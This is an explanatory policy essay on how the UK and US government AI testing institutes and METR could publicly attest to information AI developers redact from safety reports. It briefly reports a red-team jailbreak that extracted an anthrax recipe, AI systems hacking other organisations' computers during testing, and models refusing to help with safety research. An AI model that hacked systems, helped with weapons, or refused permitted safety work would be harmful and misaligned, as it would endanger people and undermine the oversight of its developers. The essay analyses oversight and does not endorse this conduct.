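# Government AI safety institutes as public witnesses to what AI developers withhold

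## The two institutes and the information that developers withhold

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence, often before the public can use it. Both date from November 2023 and have since been renamed. Their staff see models, and sometimes documents, that developers do not release. Developers publish long reports on the safety of their products but leave some information out. An outsider who has seen more than the public might be able to say whether the missing information would change readers' view of a product's safety. The value of such a statement depends on what the institutes see, what they may disclose and whom they answer to.

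### What developers publish

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When such a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it has. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Before it has the model, the company writes a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities would count as dangerous and what precautions the company will take once a model reaches them. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it presents its argument for how much danger its models pose at a given date.

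Much of the evidence behind these documents comes from red-teaming, or attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described a UK AISI red team at work. Four experts asked a chatbot what they would need to make anthrax as a weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

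### Why they leave things out

The chatbot's name is an information hazard, meaning true information that helps someone do harm once it is published. Here, the name would tell a would-be poisoner which chatbot to attack. Publishing it would also embarrass the company that makes the chatbot, so leaving it out spared the company, even if nobody at the newspaper or the institute cared about that.

Developers also withhold some information to protect their defences. Explaining exactly what triggers a filter would show attackers how to evade it, and fully describing how a developer guards a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) would help a thief. Developers keep trade secrets too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it "is commercially sensitive, like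 compute or training information".

Embarrassment is not among those reasons, but critics raise it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts a summer of disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' computers during testing. In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter is part of a campaign for binding law. It names no particular incident that a company hid, though the signatories would be unable to name one that had been hidden well.

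### One sentence in two versions

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has a public version and a private one. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two wordings. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

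In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

It is unclear whether the omission was justified. The public sentence was not false, but the omitted sentence admits doubt and contains no method, so it is hard to see how a rival could have used it. Still, it was in a document full of confidential figures, and Anthropic may have had a reason for its edits that isn't apparent from the one line that later became public.

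On the same day as that review, METR released its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which was redacted much more heavily. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could hardly describe some of them without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

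An ordinary reader cannot judge whether a redaction is justified without reading the redacted text. A company hiding a valuable method and a company hiding a bad result would print the same black bar and offer the same explanation. An unmarked omission is worse, because the reader does not know that anything is missing.

### What an outsider with access can add

Somebody who has read both versions can tell the public how they differ. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers learned that its main conclusions about risk had been published freely but most of the best evidence had not. Such terms vary. Sixteen days earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let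 Anthropic veto the whole text. They stated that the company had cut nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. In both cases readers still have to trust the reviewers, who have less reason than the developer to slant their account. Anthropic itself lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, and says that they should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Taylor, who set up the US centre, emphasises public, standardised tests instead. He wants them to close what he calls "verification asymmetry", the widening gap between what AI can do and what anyone can check. He contrasts the summer's hacking incidents with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check without relying on a witness. Where public tests can do the same for safety, they are plainly better than anybody's assurance, but they can't cover everything.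 No public benchmark can establish what a company's staff saw an unreleased model do last month, and publishing a really good test of knowledge about biological weapons would be dangerous. In such cases, someone still has to look and report what they find.

A government body has some claim to the role of public witness because it is publicly funded and can call on people who know about weapons and intelligence. Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister of Britain, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

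### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a meeting that Sunak, its founder, held at 10 Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By his account, they were themselves surprised at the pace of development. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the institute's chair, joined the government that June. He recalls in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had only one AI researcher when he arrived. Sunak announced the institute in November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By the following May, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before release.

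The institute is still a directorate of that department. The AI Security Institute's website gives its purpose as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its stated audience is governments, and the public benefits because governments know more. In an episode of November 2026, the institute informed the prime minister before the public. It had written to Andy Burnham about growing risks, and the public could read the letter because he asked for its release, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The letter told him that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government also tries to inform the public directly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier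 AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that the government published its first overview of two years of testing partly to strengthen transparency and improve public understanding.

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the change to "Security" came with new partners, including the Home Office and the science arm of the Ministry of Defence, and a new team to research criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* of "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The institute continued to cooperate with developers. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* includes a statement from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promising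 to keep working with the institute on evaluations.

The institute's focus narrowed only partly. Ministers wanted to prioritise crime and national security, but the institute still lists alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend), human control of AI and influence on people's opinions among its research areas.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It reached its first formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to a wiki summary, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

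On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, read the announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both readings have some merit, since the testing continued but officials began to describe the centre as a service to industry.

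The third name followed an order Trump gave in late September 2026 for federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the order gives the new term the old term's definition in federal law, so the subject matter did not change. By 12 October, when Reuters (2026) published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is still more familiar.

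Its mission differs from the British one in ways that matter for a witness. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against what NIST considers unnecessary foreign regulation. Its stated tasks do not include studying loss of human control over AI or, at least by name, the acceleration of AI research by AI, which was the subject of the evidence that Anthropic had METR remove. The centre's staff could in principle examine both.

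### Size and budgets

UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, but how much larger depends on the measure. UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The New York Times compares £360 million in government backing for UK AISI with about $10 million for CAISI "this year". The £360 million is a total that cannot be an annual figure, so the resulting ratio of nearly fifty to one is meaningless.

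Two accounts compare the American and British institutes' budgets but reach different ratios, mostly because only one counts a loan to CAISI, the American institute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, says the British institute has "almost six times the funding". *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year that CAISI receives from Congress. Transformer counts about $15 million, because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The British budget of £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is 5.9 times Transformer's figure for CAISI and 8.8 times the Associated Press's, slightly more than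 the Associated Press's rounded ratio.

The gap between the two institutes may grow. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the British institute an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A US House committee had considered a bill that would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, and another draft law mentioned $100 million.

Staff counts are rougher. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in London, but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams. Transformer says it has over three times as many staff as CAISI, which would leave the American centre with a few dozen people. They have a very good reputation and include Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Neither government can match the companies' pay. The top salary at UK AISI below the senior leaders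 is £145,000, and some of its researchers turned down packages worth millions.

By December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to Beaumont. NIST gives no comparable total in its description of the American centre, CAISI, but it does list individual pieces of work, such as an assessment of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the parameters of this open-weight model, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test it.

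### No power to license or block

Neither institute licenses AI models or can stop a release. UK AISI has no regulatory power. According to its factsheet, its findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. In the United States, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer.

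Governments can intervene themselves, as the American government did in 2026 when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models only days before they went offline, but according to Transformer, the Commerce Department and a group of presidential advisers made the decision, and CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it. The government has generally preferred not to compel companies. The president declined to burden the industry with heavy regulation in the preamble to his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), and the safety pact that he asked companies to join in September is voluntary.

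The institutes have no powers of their own, so their only influence comes from what they tell developers, ministers and sometimes the public. The New York Times notes that UK AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, and that the institute shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies.

### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rishi Sunak announces the UK institute at Bletchley Park; the US announces its own | The New York Times; EA Crux Project |
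| April 2024 | The two governments sign a memorandum on joint work in AI safety testing | AI Security Institute |
| August 2024 | The US institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | EA Crux Project |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute replaces "Safety" with "Security" in its name | AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Carvao |
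| December 2025 | UK AISI publishes its first Frontier AI Trends Report | Beaumont |
| June 2026 | President Trump issues Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security | White House |
| June 2026 | The Trump administration stops CAISI from publishing its model assessments | Transformer |
| 12 October 2026 | News emerges of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | Reuters |
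| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham has UK AISI publish its letter to him on growing risks | Prime Minister's Office |

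## What it means to attest to something the public cannot see

A body that cannot block a release can still vouch for something it has seen. Accountants and standards bodies call a formal statement of this kind an attestation. NIST's glossary includes a definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, under which an attestation is a statement, "based on a decision, that fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Computer engineers use the word differently, for hardware that stores measurements and signs them digitally. An older version of the ISO/IEC definition, in Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), adds that such an assurance does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a US auditing standard, the accountant reports on a subject or an assertion "that is the responsibility of another party".

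AI developers make claims about material that readers cannot inspect. An attestation is a public statement, by a party that has seen the withheld material, that a claim about it is true, made so that others can rely on it. It has five parts: a stated claim, access to the material that bears on the claim, a method of checking, wording that the attester controls, and consequences for the attester if the attestation is wrong.

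### The five parts in a worked case

All five appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company gave METR the report both with and without redactions, and asked it to comment publicly on them. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. METR thought it was valuable "for us to attest to this fact", because readers then had some assurance that nothing else was missing.

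That claim is precise enough that anyone holding both texts can settle it by comparing them. Other claims in the same review were less precise. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex tasks". METR mostly agreed, but complained that the company had not specified how complex, and suggested defining the limit by the length of the task. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, considers this a general problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she calls developers' claims about loss of control "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. A witness can do little to verify a claim if nobody has worked out what it rules out.

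An outside reviewer needs access to the material its claim is about. METR had the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests, and it interviewed key employees. Testers who had spent a month attacking Opus 4 without reading the report could not have attested to the redactions, however much they had learned about the model.

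METR asked four questions about the redactions: how extensive they were, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. Other methods are more or less thorough, and the words "we checked" could describe any of them. In accounting, an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" only limited assurance, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three similar tiers planned for the institute's model tests, from automated tests that take a few days and give low confidence to expert work lasting several weeks.

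An evaluator can easily lose control over the wording of its report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Participants could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR described these terms as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval, but acknowledged that they did not provide robust accountability. By November 2026 METR had secured better terms, and its study of Anthropic's research speed included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

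The standard definitions do not mention a penalty for being wrong, but it belongs here because a witness with nothing to lose has little reason to look hard. METR mostly risks its reputation. A government institute would too, and it would also answer to ministers. However, the secrecy that protects the developer's material weakens this penalty, because if nobody else ever reads the passage, nobody finds out that the witness misread it. This is one reason Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would gain less by choosing friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not want readers to have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions as well. On her view, an attestation is safest when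 it covers a plain fact, such as what kind of information a redacted passage contains, and riskiest when it covers a verdict such as "the risk is low".

### Evaluation, audit, certification, endorsement and regulation

The institutes mostly do evaluations, which measure a model. UK AISI's methods include automated question sets, red-teaming by experts, and studies of whether people perform a task better with an AI system than with existing tools such as internet search. The results can support an attestation, but a score for a product that anyone can use is only a measurement, because other people can repeat it.

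An audit checks conduct or records against a standard, and AI safety has few standards to check against. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Cotra made much the same complaint in September 2026. An auditor can still check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but the company wrote that standard itself.

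Certification is formally a type of attestation, and NIST's definitions of certification include "third-party attestation." A certifier declares that a product meets a set of requirements, whereas someone who attests to a redaction may be saying only that the hidden passage matches the developer's description of it. That statement could be true even if the product is dangerous.

Endorsement requires no access. A minister can endorse a company by praising it at a signing ceremony without having read anything. Regulation requires the power to make and enforce rules, which neither institute has.

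### Six public acts, from weakest to strongest

What an institute does in public about a model that it may have examined can be placed on a scale.

1. Silence. The institute publishes nothing about the model. It may have found nothing, found something that it cannot disclose, or never had the model. The last of these does happen: according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic launched that model without first giving it to UK AISI.
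2. Confirmation that a test took place. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests", meaning tests before a model's public release. That sentence tells readers that somebody looked, and nothing about what they saw.
3. A finding relayed by the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes an example. Anthropic had written that its earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, and that this was "especially prevalent in testing by the UK AI Security Institute". The finding is informative, but the company chose the words and decided what else to pass on.
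4. Results pooled without names. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* analyses trends across evaluations going back to November 2023. Here the institute chooses the words, but a pooled result does not let readers hold a particular company to anything.
5. A named report. In November 2024 both institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a report can have gaps of its own. Of the biological tests, only the American results appeared, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out.
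6. A statement on a redaction. The institute declares that a particular passage the developer removed is accurate, and that the developer was justified in removing it.

The acts are ordered by how far the institute commits itself on the withheld material, not by how much a reader learns. A long named report may teach the public far more about a model than one line about a redaction, but only the last act addresses the redacted material itself.

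That last act also combines two separate judgements, one about whether the hidden passage is true and one about whether the developer has a good reason to hide it. METR's published work covers the reasons more thoroughly than the truth. In March 2026 it judged five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

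METR depended more on Anthropic when checking accuracy. During the 2025 review, it asked for more detail on how Anthropic had calculated the growth between models in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. This figure was one of the few redactions that affected METR's own assessment. METR persuaded Anthropic to tell readers that the estimate existed and that METR had seen it. But METR's evidence on such points came from Anthropic's documents, written answers and staff.

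A statement about marked cuts also does not cover what the developer never wrote down. METR did not review whether Anthropic's 2026 report should have included what Anthropic told METR privately. Anthropic disclosed to METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, and that there were methodological problems with its experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Both facts were worth knowing, and readers learned them from METR.

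An attester may also find against the developer, as METR partly did over Anthropic's public sentence about its research speed-up.

### Three hard cases

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a named report by a government body, but it does not attest to withheld material, because outsiders can test the same open-weight model. A tester may keep its own questions secret, as UK AISI does with details of its methods. Readers then take something on trust, but the tester, not the developer, is withholding it. Testing the downloaded model cannot reveal what Z.ai has kept to itself, such as any internal incidents.

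A developer's thanks to an institute falls short for a different reason, which is that the developer is the one making the statement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with finding universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The account is specific and unflattering enough to be believable, and the testers clearly had access. But the institutes are not answerable for the account if it is wrong or incomplete.

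When an institute responds to a company's account of their joint work, it can be unclear whether the institute is attesting to that account. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote that it was "pleased that Anthropic and OpenAI have shared insights" into the joint work. This offers some reassurance, since an institute would probably object publicly, or at least not express pleasure, if a company's account were badly wrong. But being pleased that a company has published an account is weaker than saying the account is accurate and complete. If UK AISI had added a sentence saying that, it would have attested to the findings the companies relayed.

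A private briefing to ministers can have every part of an attestation except a public audience. The government planned for such briefings from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) proposed that the institute work with a central risk unit to feed current information from frontier developers into government. Ministers may act on what they hear, and the public may benefit without knowing it, but nobody outside can rely on a statement they have not seen. If a minister later says "we have been briefed", that only confirms that a conversation took place. Publication can solve this problem, as it did when Burnham had UK AISI's letter released, but the published text also has to make a claim about something withheld, and the letter's warning about safety techniques concerned the whole field rather than something withheld.

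### How UK AISI described its role

In the same founding paper, the government came close to describing a public witness. It observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that competition law and concern for intellectual property limited what firms could tell one another. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the institute "could act as a trusted intermediary", passing information on responsibly to those who needed it, including the public, policymakers, regulators, companies and other countries. But an intermediary of this sort need not vouch for the information it passes on.

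The AI Safety Institute described its role cautiously in its more detailed statement of February 2024. It called itself an independent evaluator and "a secondary check", not a regulator. It said that its tests were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". The founding paper had contained the same disclaimer. The institute gave its feedback without any warranty of accuracy and took no responsibility for developers' decisions to release. It aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

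The refusal to warrant accuracy does not seem to undermine the institute's attestations, because an institute that refuses legal liability can still lose its reputation if it is wrong. It would undermine them if taken literally, as a refusal to accept any responsibility for errors. But the sentence concerns feedback, much of which goes to developers, and lawyers put similar language in most technical advice. Even a formal statement of conformity under the ISO definition carries no legal guarantee by itself.

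By October 2024, UK AISI envisaged a somewhat larger role for itself. *Early lessons* still described the science as "too nascent" for certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. But the first benefit it listed for outside testing was "an independent source of verification of claims made by companies". These positions are compatible and leave room for attestation, because an institute that cannot declare a model safe may still be able to confirm that a particular safeguard works as its developer claims.

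UK AISI drafts its report before it receives a model, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make, so that it has less scope to choose a convenient claim after seeing the results. But it keeps its methods confidential to stop anyone from manipulating the tests, which makes its results harder for outsiders to check. In October 2024 it was still working out how much it had to share for others to trust those results. It also wrote that verification supports public confidence, but it described the output as feedback to companies. The public can hardly gain confidence from that feedback unless the institute or the company publishes it.

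The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* (May 2024) that UK AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for tests in the settings where people use AI, carried out with the regulators of those sectors, and for legal powers to replace voluntary cooperation. UK AISI had already said that it would not give that assurance, so the criticism was as much of its remit as of its performance.

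### Has either institute vouched for a redaction?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is known to have stated that a particular redacted passage was accurate and its redaction justified, but the evidence is limited. UK AISI lists its organisational posts from September 2023 to December 2025, and no title suggests such a statement. A technical report could still contain one, or one could have appeared in 2026. There is no comparable list for CAISI, so an American example could more easily have been missed.

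The known examples come from private reviewers, mainly METR. When Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions, it named METR, the nonprofit SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. Government institutes, by contrast, mainly test models, and a team can test a model thoroughly without seeing the unredacted version of what its developer wrote about it.

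## How unreleased models and confidential material reach the institutes

Developers decide which version of a model to send the institutes, how long the testers may have it, and whether to explain how its safeguards work. A tester who has spent a few days asking a model questions can say much less about it than one who has also studied the design of its filters, though both could truthfully report that they had tested it.

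### One model's route to the testers

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after both institutes had tested it. That month, Britain's AI Security Institute described its general procedure in *Early lessons*. *Early lessons* and the American announcements give a fair idea of how the model reached the institutes, although *Early lessons* partly describes how the British institute would like to work, and the institute may not have received everything it wanted from Anthropic.

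The US AI Safety Institute's route to unreleased models began with separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 54 days later, so the institute probably had it for less than eight weeks before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* refers only to "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

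UK AISI prepares its tests and draft reports before a model arrives, so that staff can start immediately if the release is imminent. It gives each main company and each testing exercise its own code name, and it restricts information to named groups of people who need it.

UK AISI then wants both the version of the model the public will get, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, and a "helpful only" version, which lacks that training and tries to answer everything. It also wants to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples the testers choose.

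The testers usually work through an application programming interface (API), according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their software sends questions to the model and collects its answers, while the model normally stays on computers the developer controls. A developer could therefore record the questions and train a later model to answer them well. UK AISI asks for "non-logging guarantees" to protect its tests.

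UK AISI also asks to talk regularly, before and during testing, with the employees who know the model best. They can explain which safeguards the company plans to use and how to get the best performance out of the model. The institute wants the company's internal test results too, to compare with its own.

Time is often the tightest limit. UK AISI planned three tiers of testing in 2024, and even the quickest, the automated tests, took one to two weeks, including time to check and write up the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its source is Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which labels the evaluations that outsiders performed before release. At 2024 speeds, a week would have been enough to run the automated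 tests but hardly enough to report on them properly, though UK AISI may well have become faster since. It had also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one, but it did not yet know how close the resemblance had to be.

The institutes' last step before a model's release is to report their findings to the developer. UK AISI wants to do this early enough for the company to act on them, and NIST planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI.

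### What each kind of access can establish

Testers with black-box access can only question a model and read its answers. If the model writes a working cyberattack, they know it can, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because they may have asked badly or run out of time, or the model may have refused to do something it was able to do. UK AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get anything close to the most that a determined user could get from a model.

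The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model that testers examine differs from the one later used in products. Because small changes can affect a model's behaviour unpredictably, a finding about a near-final version is good evidence about the released one only if someone can say what changed in between, and usually only the developer can.

Testing a model without its safeguards helps separate what it can do from what it refuses to do. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its American counterpart. A forum post called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that this access must have been "maximally shallow", because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any, and because the company described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal. The post contrasted this with Google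 DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The argument is fairly weak because it relies on what Anthropic left unsaid, but the worry behind it is sound, since users with months to get around the refusals may discover abilities that a tester with a few days missed.

Testers also need the ordinary version with safeguards. A model without safeguards may give dangerous answers that the public could never obtain, and testing it alone would not show how well the safeguards work.

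Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Charnock and colleagues, this text helps testers distinguish a real limit on what the model can do from a refusal or a performance that only looks poor. For example, if a model writes that it ought not to help with a question about toxins and then gives a useless answer, that answer is poor evidence of ignorance. UK AISI's October 2024 list of needs did not include reasoning text, which few models produced at the time.

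Some testers can see more than a model's answers. Log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is, make test scores less noisy. Activations, the internal signals a model produces as it works, can help testers find attacks that they would miss by only asking questions. Charnock and colleagues call this limited access grey-box, and full access, including the ability to fine-tune, white-box. A developer can offer much of this access through an API without handing over the model's weights (its parameters).

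Testers who hold the weights themselves, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, can run the model as often as they like and know that nobody has altered it between tests. Neither institute is publicly known to have held the weights of a leading closed model, and developers have an obvious reason to refuse, since anyone who stole them would have the whole product. Even log-probabilities have let outsiders work out parts of a model's architecture. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to the security risks they bring.

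Confidential information about a model lets a tester check what the company claims. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. It said they had also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Testers who know how a filter works can target its weakest point and say whether it works as the company describes. No government testers are known to have had closer access to the confidential material behind a developer's safety claims. But the information still comes from the developer, and Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators often cannot verify it.

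Classified settings let testers use secrets of their own, but give them no further access to the model. UK AISI says that working out in detail how an AI system might contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. An expert who is allowed to discuss a weapon's design can recognise a correct answer that a university chemist might misjudge. The drawback for the public is that results that depend on classified knowledge are harder to publish.

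Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. They think black-box access with very little information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a sudden jump in capability or a release that depends on the test results. The access UK AISI wanted in 2024 was well above the lowest level, since it included fine-tuning and the company's internal results.

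### What the companies promised at Bletchley

UK AISI's claim to see unreleased models goes back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, but it is hard to establish what the companies promised there. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told MPs that it welcomed commitments from the companies "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models".

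The published outcome of the session is much vaguer. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the participants, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. They accepted that somebody should assess the risks of new models before and after release, but no company committed to giving a specific model to a specific institute.

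In February 2024 UK AISI reported that it had started testing models from leading companies before release. By then, according to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily, sources close to the companies had pointed out that the tests did not legally oblige them to change or delay a product, and had said that the companies wanted the institute to work faster.

That spring Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access before release, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other companies worried about leaks of intellectual property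 and delays to their releases.

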